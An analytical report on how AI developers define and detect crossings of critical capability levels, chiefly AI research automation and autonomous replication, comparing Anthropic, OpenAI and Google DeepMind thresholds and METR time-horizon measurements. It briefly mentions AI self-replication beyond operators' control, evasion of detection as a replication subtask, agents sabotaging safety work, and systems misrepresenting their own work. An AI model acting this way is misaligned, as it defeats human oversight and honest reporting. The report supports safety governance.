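# Detecting a gradual crossing of critical AI capability levels as it happens

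## What is a critical capability level, and what does it mean to cross one gradually?

A critical capability level is a level of AI capability at which a developer or regulator calls for stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the term in a plan for managing severe risks from its most capable models. Other AI companies have similar plans, which the industry calls frontier safety frameworks, but use their own names for the levels. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

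The frameworks rest on a conditional promise. In the version in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and it delays its work if they are not ready. Typical safeguards are monitoring, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and protecting its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. People who disagree about how soon a capability will arrive can accept the same promise, since those who expect a long wait expect to do little more than testing until then. The promise has since loosened in places. Anthropic at first promised to pause development if it could not put safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the company's policy. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what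 it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry.

Developers could have tied their promises to computing power or to the probability of harm, and capability is a compromise between the two. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, compares these options. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, because better algorithms get more out of the same machines. The probability of harm would be the most direct guide, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably.

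Two levels matter most in what follows. The first is AI research automation, where AI systems do the work of the researchers and engineers who develop AI. Better AI would then speed up the development of still better AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that this loop could compress years of progress into months. Other dangerous capabilities would arrive sooner, while fewer people would be close enough to the work to notice mistakes.

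The second is autonomous replication. An agent is a model with tools that carries out a task over many steps. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent copying its weights, code and running environment to other machines without human supervision. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but not copies running elsewhere. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might form lasting, hard-to-contain networks outside their operators' infrastructure.

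### Capability, indicator, trigger condition, declaration

Disputes over whether a model has crossed a level often run four things together.

A model's true capability is what it can do when someone gets the best out of it. Nobody observes this directly, since a model that fails a test may pass with a different prompt, further training or better tools. Testers call the effort they put into such improvements "elicitation". In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google aims to test its models with added tools and extra computing power, because outsiders may try harder than the company does to draw out a capability. Google makes an exception for AI research, because it expects no other group to put much more effort into automating that work than it does. It therefore also counts its own experience of AI speeding up its research as evidence.

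An indicator is a measurable quantity that is evidence of the capability. The most familiar kind is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. Other indicators come from inside companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking, among other things, how a developer's spending shifts from labour to capital. Anthropic has reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

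Indicators of a capability may not match the capability itself. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two 2025 studies of autonomous replication, which tested models that newer ones have since surpassed. Pan and colleagues ran a few integrated scenarios and found weak signs of the ability. Black and colleagues tested many separate subtasks and found that the models fell short of what replication would need. No model in either study kept itself going through a realistic series of obstacles, such as acquiring resources and evading detection, so even high scores on the subtasks would not have proved that a model could replicate autonomously.

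A trigger condition is the written test for whether a level counts as reached. It specifies when an indicator or a judgement is a reason to act. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, finds that most policies compare a described capability with test results. Many of the newest indicators have no trigger condition. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on the automation of their research, but neither has proposed a value at which limits would apply.

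Finally, a person or body declares that the condition holds. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions on risk assessments. The policy makes this declaration part of its AI research threshold, which counts as met "if we determine" that certain facts are true. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges a model's level of risk, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks the company down for not specifying the criteria the group will use.

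A company can also respond without declaring that a model has crossed a level. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers applied stronger safeguards because they could not rule out a crossing. That reason reflects the limits of their evidence and leaves open whether a crossing had happened.

### Three times and the gaps between them

A crossing has three dates. The crossing time is when the true capability passes the level. The alarm time is when an indicator first meets an agreed standard for a warning. The declaration time is when the responsible people state that the trigger condition holds. If work on safeguards starts only after the declaration, they will be ready even later. The months below are invented to show the arithmetic.

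| Month | Event | Time used up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Crossing: the true capability passes the level | |
| 4 | Alarm: a scheduled test picks it up | 4 months of detection delay |
| 6 | Declaration: the company confirms the result | 2 months of review |
| 12 | Stronger safeguards are ready | 6 months of building |

The model spends twelve months above the level without the required safeguards. Most frameworks address this with a buffer, an alarm point set below the level. The unprotected period is *D* + *R* + *L* − *B*, or zero if the buffer is large enough, where *D* is the detection delay, *R* is the review time, *L* is the time needed to build safeguards, and *B* is the time a model takes to climb from the alarm point to the level.

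A twelve-month buffer is wide at the present pace. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Chan and colleagues read METR's figures as showing that it has doubled about every three months since 2024. At that rate, it grows sixteenfold in twelve months. If the critical level were set at projects of forty working days, the alarm would have to sound when models could complete tasks of two and a half working days, and many people would call that a false alarm.

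All three gaps exist in practice. When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite of its policy, it said that it had supported a long laboratory trial on biological risk and that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. The gap also grows when companies time their tests to releases, because they use models internally before outsiders can examine the public versions. Google requires its full assessment before a new model's first external deployment, though it may also check earlier versions. For AI research automation, that can be late, because the model may already have been helping to build its successor.

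Review and publication take time as well. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months. It also promises an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already publicly analysed. This deadline doesn't limit how long after a crossing the company can take to make that determination. Safeguards against the most severe risks may also need significant resources and lead time, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

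### Three shapes of crossing

In the simplest case, a capability rises smoothly past a fixed threshold. The time horizon behaves roughly this way, with each generation of models handling somewhat longer tasks until they pass the length set in the framework. The past trend gives an approximate date for the crossing in advance.

In another case, the rate of progress changes. Google and Anthropic both have conditions of this kind for AI research. Progress is usually measured in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, so effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9).

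A change of rate can itself be gradual. Chan and colleagues model a case in which AI does all AI research, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Progress is then ten times faster after roughly 17 months. By the same arithmetic, it is twice as fast after nine or ten months, without ever jumping. The estimates behind the model are uncertain, and for two of the three research fields that supply them, the 90% interval includes values at which progress would slow down instead. Even so, a gradual acceleration is hard to detect as it happens, because a rate can only be measured over a period of time and an observer needs data from after the change to see it.

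In the remaining case, capabilities improve smoothly but the practical effect is sudden. A January 2026 argument about coding agents gives an example. In February 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was somewhat useful to programmers. By November, Claude Opus 4.5 could take over much of their work, with no sign of a new method behind it. Skill and reliability had improved gradually, but within nine months the answer to whether an agent could do the job had changed from no to yes.

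Some arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a project has 100 steps and one uncorrected error ruins it. With a 4% chance of error at each step, an agent finishes about 2% of projects. Halve the error rate three times, to 0.5%, and it finishes about 61%. The error rate improves by the same proportion each time, while the agent goes from useless to useful. Andy Jones of Anthropic has made a similar point about chess, where engines gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later to lose 90%. (On the standard rating formula that swing needs about fifteen years at 50 points a year, so the figures are rough, but fifteen years out of forty is still quick.)

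How far this applies to AI research is debatable. A research job consists of many tasks, and if AI becomes able to do them at different times, the share it can do may rise smoothly. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, one of whom objected to the "all or nothing view" of automation and expected something much more gradual. But if a few hard tasks hold up all the rest, AI's contribution could jump when it masters the last of them. How gradual the change looks also depends on the indicator. A test that counts only finished projects shows almost no change until late, whereas the error rate per step changes throughout, though it can be used to predict a date only if we know how low it has to go.

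### Why a vague level has no exact date

Philosophers call a term vague when it has borderline cases that no further fact would settle. One grain of sand is not a heap and a million grains are, but no single grain makes the difference. "Substantial" acceleration of AI progress is vague in the same way. A 2% speed-up is not substantial and a tenfold speed-up is, but there is no exact figure at which a speed-up becomes substantial, and so no exact day on which the level is crossed. It can still be clear at a later date that the level has been crossed.

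Vagueness differs from uncertainty, which better measurement can reduce. Anthropic reports a "zone of ambiguity" around its levels, and its biology example is largely a matter of uncertainty. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. The dispute over replication involves vagueness. *Smokey, This Is Not 'Nam, or Already Over the Red Line*, an essay on such limits, describes how online debate about whether models already self-replicate turns into a debate about what should count as self-replication. People can disagree about what should count even when they agree on every test result.

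One way to define a critical capability level is to stipulate a threshold. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* proposes a halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, about the time a good researcher needs to produce a paper for a leading conference. The proposal concedes that the figure is "somewhat arbitrary" but sees value in fixing it beforehand. Field and colleagues describe a specification problem with such thresholds: the more precise they are, the less closely they match the danger they stand for. A two-month threshold would give the trigger condition an exact date, subject to measurement error, but would not make it any clearer when AI research becomes dangerously automated.

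*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* gives an example of a threshold crossed without a clear date. It argues that AI has already met, or nearly met, conditions that someone might have set in 2020 for pausing development, including behaviour that looks deceptive. Because the list was written in hindsight, it is weak evidence of what anyone would have promised. Still, Chan and colleagues list today's systems misrepresenting their own work as a known weakness, and nobody can say exactly when this began.

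When a capability level is vaguely defined, the crossing time is better treated as a period. The period starts when well-informed judges no longer all agree that the level has yet to be reached, and it ends when they all agree that it has been reached. Detection delay therefore has a lower value, measured from the end of the period, and an upper value, measured from the start. An alarm that sounds during the period is neither clearly late nor clearly false.

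## Which conditions do AI developers say would count as a crossing?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each defined when AI research automation would reach a critical level. Some of their conditions concern what a model can do, others how much of the research staff it could replace, and the rest how fast AI as a whole is improving. None of the three developers ties the level itself to a test score. A developer could meet one kind of condition long before another, so the date of any declaration depends heavily on which condition is used.

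### Anthropic: replace the staff or double the pace

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the condition now in force. The policy took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. The capability level covers AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research, because that work suits today's models and is easier to assess than other fields. Anthropic counts the level as reached if it determines that either of two things is true.

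One condition is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If those staff cost $1 billion a year (an invented figure), models that could do all their work for $5 billion would qualify, but models that could do only 95% of it would not, even at $100 million. The condition concerns ability, so it could be met before Anthropic had replaced anyone. But the company would know for certain only after handing over all the work, and until then it has to extrapolate from the tasks that models already do. The work also changes over time. As models take over the coding, researchers spend more of the day choosing problems and checking results, and models have to be able to do that too.

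The other route is "dramatic acceleration", which has two parts. First, Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities overall to improve at double the rate of two baselines. One baseline is the rate it would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to AI research. The other is the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three model generations, without such contributions. If *r* is the actual or expected rate, *c* the rate expected without AI's help and *h* the fastest past rate, the condition is

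*r* ≥ 2 × max(*c*, *h*).

Anthropic can calculate *h* from its records once it has decided which generations came before AI's contribution became significant. Nobody can observe *c*, the pace of progress if the company's researchers didn't have its models. The three-generation rule applies only to *h* and prevents one unusually good release from setting the baseline. The policy sets no minimum period for the doubled rate, so Anthropic could act on one fast generation or wait for several.

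Second, it must be plausible that automation is a substantial cause of the doubling, rather than more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. The causal link must also be such that continuing the trend "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration". The standard of proof is lower for the cause than for the forecast, which is sensible for a warning because the cause is hard to prove. But it means that good measurements of current progress cannot show on their own whether the condition is met.

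The word "expect" allows Anthropic to declare a crossing before the doubling shows up in any data, and the policy sets no limit on how far ahead the company may look. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of November 10 in which Anthropic determined, based on what it expects from future models, that it had met the threshold.

Doubling the pace of AI progress is also a higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic points out that doubling the input to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress, so its researchers could all work twice as fast without meeting the condition.

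Other parts of the policy also depend on this threshold, because it defines the models that Anthropic calls "highly capable". If a risk report covers such models and Anthropic removes important information from the public version, an outside reviewer must examine the full version. Anthropic also promises to delay development as needed if it has, or is about to have, such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

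### Five wordings in less than two years

Anthropic has revised this condition repeatedly, most often in 2026.

| Version | Condition for AI research | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Models can significantly advance AI development | Not in the company's summary |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Lower level: models can fully automate entry-level AI research. Higher level: they can dramatically accelerate effective scaling | Entry-level staff; past rate of scaling |
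| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of AI progress into one | Progress from 2018 to 2024 |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models could replace all research staff, or progress doubles | Current staff; the rate expected without AI's help |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same two routes, with a stricter test for doubling | Current staff; the higher of the rate expected without AI and the fastest past rate |

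The split of March 2025 was meant to clarify which capabilities would call for safeguards beyond those Anthropic already planned. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, when it could do an entry-level researcher's job. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this level, but added that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the condition, so Anthropic never had to say when its models met it, although it had been watching for that moment for almost a year. A separate level, for AI in a position to sabotage high-stakes work, covers some of the same risk.

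Version 3.0 was also ambiguous about whether "two years of progress in one" meant that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) chose the first meaning. It also added the replacement route and changed the baseline from a span of calendar years to an estimate of progress without AI. Anthropic presented the revision mainly as a clarification, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold in the change log.

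The July revision dealt with a case raised in discussion. Suppose progress once ran at 10 units a year, would have slowed to 5 by now without AI, and still runs at 10 because AI makes up the difference. This meets the first part of the test under the April wording, because 10 is double 5, but under the July wording progress would have to reach 20. Anthropic reasons that if AI is only offsetting a slowdown from other causes, the trend may well continue at its present pace. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-reinforcing improvement, and it admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

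That is a fair reading of what acceleration means, but a company where AI does 90% of the research while the overall pace stays level would not qualify by either route, even if its staff could no longer follow most of the work. In July, Anthropic also replaced its April requirement that a continued trend "could" bring further acceleration with a requirement that this seem likely. Both July changes make the condition harder to meet.

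### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) defines two levels for what OpenAI calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. OpenAI must then tighten security. It also treats High as an early milestone, by which it should have made significant progress on the larger investments that the next level will require.

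OpenAI's Critical level is fully automated AI research, for which it gives two indicators. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is a model that causes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of such an improvement is the step from its o1 model to o3, which would take four weeks at that speed. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

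These levels may change. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company would revise its framework, after preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the separate Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the plan as a rewrite. OpenAI's post describes new monitoring and isolation of research systems but has no new wording for self-improvement. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company was still working on a framework to codify this.

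On November 30, OpenAI went further, arguing in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that the proposal leaves the exact threshold open. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have replaced the two self-improvement levels, so the April 2025 wording is the latest.

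OpenAI also has research goals that sound like these levels. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company believed it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Such a system is probably less help than a mid-career engineer, but OpenAI's researchers can run many copies at once. Whether these copies together reach the High level depends on how OpenAI weighs their number against their seniority, which its definition doesn't specify.

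Google DeepMind also has separate levels for accelerating AI development and automating it. In the wording it published in September 2025, the acceleration level applies once AI has been used to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than historical rates. Google doesn't specify how much faster is "substantially" faster. The automation level applies once a model can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost. "Any" could mean at least one team or every team, and models might meet those two conditions years apart. To get earlier warning, Google sets alert thresholds, which are results on its own tests that suggest a model may reach a level before the next round of testing.

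### What anyone could observe on the day

| Condition | What it measures | Observable on the day? | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Critical, superhuman research agent | What a model can do | Partly, if there were an agreed test | The best human researchers |
| OpenAI High, an assistant for every researcher | Staff equivalent | Only with a comparison group working as in 2024 | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 |
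| Google, automation of any team | Staff replaced | Partly, by a trial with one team | The team's total cost |
| Anthropic, replacement of all research staff | Staff replaced | No, only by extrapolation | Current staff, at up to five times the cost |
| Anthropic, doubled progress | Pace | Only as a forecast | The faster of past progress and progress without AI |
| OpenAI Critical, fivefold pace | Pace | No, only after several months | Progress in 2024 |
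| Google, acceleration | Pace | No, only afterwards | Historical rates, without dates |

Conditions on what a model can do come closest to being observable, because a tester can in principle run the model and record the result the same day. But they are also the furthest from what developers worry about. A model could pass every research test and still barely speed up a company whose researchers spend most of their time waiting for computing power.

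Staff conditions are closer to the real effect, but they require a comparison with people who work without AI, and fewer and fewer people do. For example, OpenAI's High level uses a 2024 baseline, but researchers who joined after 2024 don't have one, and those who were there have since changed how they work. OpenAI could estimate the effect by asking staff or by temporarily taking AI away from some of them, but the two methods might give quite different results.

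Conditions based on the pace of progress are the closest to the feared outcome, but they take the longest to observe and need a baseline. A dated baseline such as OpenAI's 2024 lets outsiders check the calculation, but larger computers will account for some of any speed-up since then. Anthropic's estimate of progress without AI is meant to remove that effect, but only Anthropic can supply that estimate, and nobody can check it directly. Using the fastest past rate of progress as a second baseline gives outsiders something to examine, but only if Anthropic publishes the records behind it.

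### Does OpenAI's Critical level come too late?

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online essay, objects that the Critical level gives its warning too late and that nobody can measure it. If "several months" means six, progress at five times the 2024 rate would amount to two and a half years of 2024-style progress (the essay says about three) before the lagging indicator is satisfied. This assumes that the pace jumps straight to fivefold. In a gradual acceleration, progress at three and four times the 2024 rate would come first, without counting toward the threshold. Two months of internal review at the fivefold pace would then add another ten months' worth of progress.

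The leading indicator, a superhuman research scientist, is supposed to solve this, but it is already close to the danger that the level is meant to prevent. OpenAI's High level addresses this by coming much earlier, but it only requires better security, and the framework has no step between that and a halt.

The essay criticizes OpenAI for not defining a generational improvement, not offering a way to compare one release with another, and not saying how many months "several" is. The framework's only example is the step from o1 to o3, and it is unclear which pair of later models would be an equal step. This is awkward for OpenAI because its own rules allow a capability into the closely tracked categories only if it can be measured. OpenAI left autonomous replication out of those categories partly because the threat was not understood well enough, but it included self-improvement.

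The essay also argues that a fivefold acceleration might be indistinguishable from measurement error. It cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how long better algorithms take to halve the computing power needed for a given result, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The ends of that interval differ by a factor of about three, so a sustained fivefold change ought to show eventually, but a twofold change could easily go unnoticed. The objection therefore applies more strongly to Anthropic's twofold threshold than to OpenAI's fivefold one. A lower threshold triggers the alarm earlier, but crossing it is harder to distinguish from noise.

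The remaining complaints concern who decides whether a threshold has been crossed and what happens afterward. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 safety documentation listed outside evaluators for every closely tracked category except self-improvement. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protection.

The essay proposes replacing the Critical level with the halt at a two-month time horizon described earlier, with an independent body deciding when it applies. This trigger doesn't require an estimate of past progress or of a world without AI, and outsiders could measure the time horizon of any model they are allowed to test. The effect of a measurement error could also be calculated. If the time horizon doubles every three months, a measurement wrong by a factor of two would trigger the halt about three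 months early or late.

But the time horizon measures only the length of task a model can handle. The trigger would miss a company that greatly sped up its research by running thousands of agents on short tasks. It would also stop a company whose model had a two-month horizon, even if the company had too little computing power to benefit from it.

### The case for flexible wording

Anthropic defends flexible conditions largely on the basis of its own experience with fixed ones. Its 2023 policy specified tests for autonomy, including tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Within a year, Anthropic replaced the placeholder tasks with ones it thought better, and then had to disclose this as a possible breach of the letter of the policy. It also demoted its threshold for autonomous replication to a checkpoint that prompts further evaluation, because it no longer believed that the abilities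 it first described required stronger safeguards. It concluded that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or give a warning far below the level that matters.

A company can change even the fixed numbers in its voluntary policy, although readers would spot that more easily than a change to a vague condition. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the day of the February rewrite, notes that Anthropic has always been able to revise its commitments.

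The timing of the revisions counts against flexibility. Anthropic had three wordings in force between late February and early July 2026, just as its models were getting close to the threshold, and the last revision made the threshold harder to meet. The company still declared four months later that the threshold had been met, but anyone trying to date the crossing has to choose a version first. The wording also matters outside the company, since GovAI credits frameworks of this kind with providing a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

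A reasonable compromise would keep the flexible condition and add a few fixed numerical thresholds. A company that passed one would have to explain itself publicly, though it could argue that the threshold was misleading. Anthropic suggests that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible, but it has not added any to the AI research condition.

### Two thresholds from outside the companies

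Conditions written by outsiders have some of the same problems. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sets out two thresholds, following a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, civil society and government. The paper separates automating research from accelerating dangerous capabilities because each brings its own risks. Automation gives AI agents chances to sabotage safety work or misuse computing power, even if progress doesn't speed up. Acceleration leaves governments and safety researchers too little time to react.

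The first threshold is crossed when a company would lose more by giving up AI agents in its software research than by laying off half of its researchers and engineers. That is, half the staff with agents would get more done than the full staff without them. If a company with half its staff keeps a fraction *f* of its output, the uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up a team's work) must exceed 1/*f*. When output is proportional to staff, *f* is 0.5, so agents must more than double the team's output. If computing power is the main limit and half the staff can still produce 70% of the full output, an uplift of about 1.43 is enough.

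A company could test this roughly by having some teams work without agents for a month and others work with half their members, then comparing the results. People who are out of the habit of writing code by hand would do badly at first, which would exaggerate the value of the agents. Even so, this test is more practical than finding out whether models could replace everyone, and it would probably give an earlier warning. It would also cover much of what Anthropic's July wording misses, which is the case where AI does most of the work but the pace stays level.

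Clymer and colleagues suggest three indicators that a company can track monthly without such an experiment: the amount of code that agents write on their own, the agents' success at tasks that take researchers weeks, and how useful technical staff find them. The paper gives no value for any of these indicators that would count as reaching the first threshold.

The second threshold is much harder to observe. It applies when AI agents could quickly improve themselves or other systems to catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year. They would have to do this using less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training, and with help from no more than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. "Catastrophic" here means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Developers could track the pace of algorithmic progress,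 run controlled trials of uplift and watch scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. But the paper proposes no metric, because nobody can be confident that a gradual upward trend will continue for another year. Anthropic's clause about further acceleration requires a similar forecast.

The paper expresses more confidence about automation, which it says is unlikely to take developers by surprise. That is doubtful, because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's threshold by mid-July 2026, almost four months before Anthropic declared it met.

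Clymer and colleagues offer a way to depend less on the exact date of a crossing. They call their thresholds tools for communication, not triggers, and advise companies to strengthen control and security step by step as automation increases. Companies would have to start early, since they estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

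## Can capability tests show a crossing as it happens?

Developers use capability tests mainly to rule out that a model has reached a critical level. Failing a test can be good evidence that the model is still below the level, but passing doesn't show how close the model has come. Tests are therefore more useful while a crossing is far off than while it is happening.

### Ruling out a level

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model could complete a two-month research project on its own. Testing it on whole projects would be slow and expensive, so the developer picks an easier task, such as a programming job that takes a person one day, and assumes that any model capable of the project could also do the job. If the model fails after testers have made a real effort to help it succeed, the developer can conclude that it can't do the project either. A pass shows only that the model can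 do the one-day job, so the developer still doesn't know whether it could complete the project.

The least demanding capability test in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* compares a new model with an older one that the developer already considers safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on the relevant benchmarks, it is presumably safe as well, though this rarely helps with a company's strongest model. A bottleneck assessment tests for a skill that experts think the harm depends on, such as the laboratory skills a novice would need to make a biological weapon. A threat simulation has people act out much of the scenario, some with the model and some without, to measure how much the model helps. Of the three, this comes closest to showing that a danger is present. For AI research automation, a full simulation would mean handing a research team's work to the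 model, and if that succeeds, the model has probably already crossed the critical level.

The argument from failure also depends on the same things being hard for models as for people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of task models can handle probably varies by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. A model that fails a one-day job because of a narrow weakness might still be able to do most of a much longer project.

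The buffer described earlier is the distance between the test and the level, or the safety margin. If the level is the ability to complete a project of forty working days and the test uses one-day tasks, a model's time horizon must grow fortyfold to get from the test to the level. With a doubling every three months, that takes about 16 months. But once the model passes all the one-day tasks, the test no longer shows how much of the 16 months is left. Adding five-day tasks would help, because a model that has just mastered them is still about nine months from the level. A developer therefore needs a series of tests of increasing difficulty, and the time horizon is the best-known attempt to build one.

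### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025. When a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at a task that takes a person two hours, it usually finishes several times faster than the person would, so a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily mean that the model works for two hours.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a result that a program can mark. To find out how long a task takes, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and gives them largely the same instructions as the AI agent. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt. The professionals know little about the project beforehand, so their times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who already knows the code.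 Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

The model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the length of the task. If *p* is the probability of success and *t* is the human time, the curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*).

The probability of success is one half at *t* = *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The other number, *β*, determines how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*β*).

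With *h* at 12 hours and *β* at 0.6, which roughly fits METR's results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. The same curve gives a 30% chance of success on a 48-hour task and 10% on a task of about 470 hours, though no test has checked the curve that far out. Even a low success rate can be useful if wrong answers are easy to spot, because a company can run the model many times and keep the successes. A 50% horizon well below a critical level is therefore weak grounds for ruling that level out.

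Repeated attempts have limits, though. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would mostly have helped with the mixed group.

The estimates below for Opus 4.5 and earlier models come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged its task set from 170 to 228. The interval for Opus 4.6 appears in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a post by a METR researcher.

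| Model | 50% time horizon (hours) | Interval (hours) | Top of interval divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.8 | 3.3 |
| OpenAI o3 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.4 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 | 5.3 to 66 | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version, March 2026 | at least 16 | 8.5 to 55 | 6.5 |

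METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly resampling tasks and attempts from its data and refitting the curve, so the intervals show how different the estimate might have been with other tasks. Since all the models face much the same tasks, METR can rank two of them with more confidence than their overlapping intervals suggest, but this doesn't help much in judging whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold. The interval for Mythos Preview covers 2.7 doublings, or about eight months of progress at three months per doubling, so this measurement alone can't date a crossing more precisely than that.

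The human task times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. An alarm set at a fixed horizon would then go off three or four months early or late. Counting the attempts in which people failed raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's data are better evidence of how fast models are improving than of how capable they are.

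Equal steps in the time horizon may not be equal steps in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models with a more flexible curve. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes, but above 30 minutes the difficulty rose steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If difficulty also levels off across tasks that take weeks, models that reach that range could get to a critical level much sooner than the trend predicts.

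Testing a model also takes METR at least one to two weeks, and it publishes the result only once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate. It tested the early Mythos Preview in March 2026, and the result appeared on May 8. At that point, METR had not published horizons for several other recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

### When models outgrow the test

A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer measure improvement. This is a particular problem for rule-out tests. They have to be easier than the level, so a model approaching it will pass nearly all of them just when developers need to measure its progress.

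METR's test suite has few tasks long enough to measure the newest models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. In January 2026, METR acknowledged that the newest models could do all but relatively few of the tasks. When it published the result for Mythos Preview in May, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A level set at forty working days would still be more than four doublings beyond those 16 hours, or two working days, which is about 13 months away.

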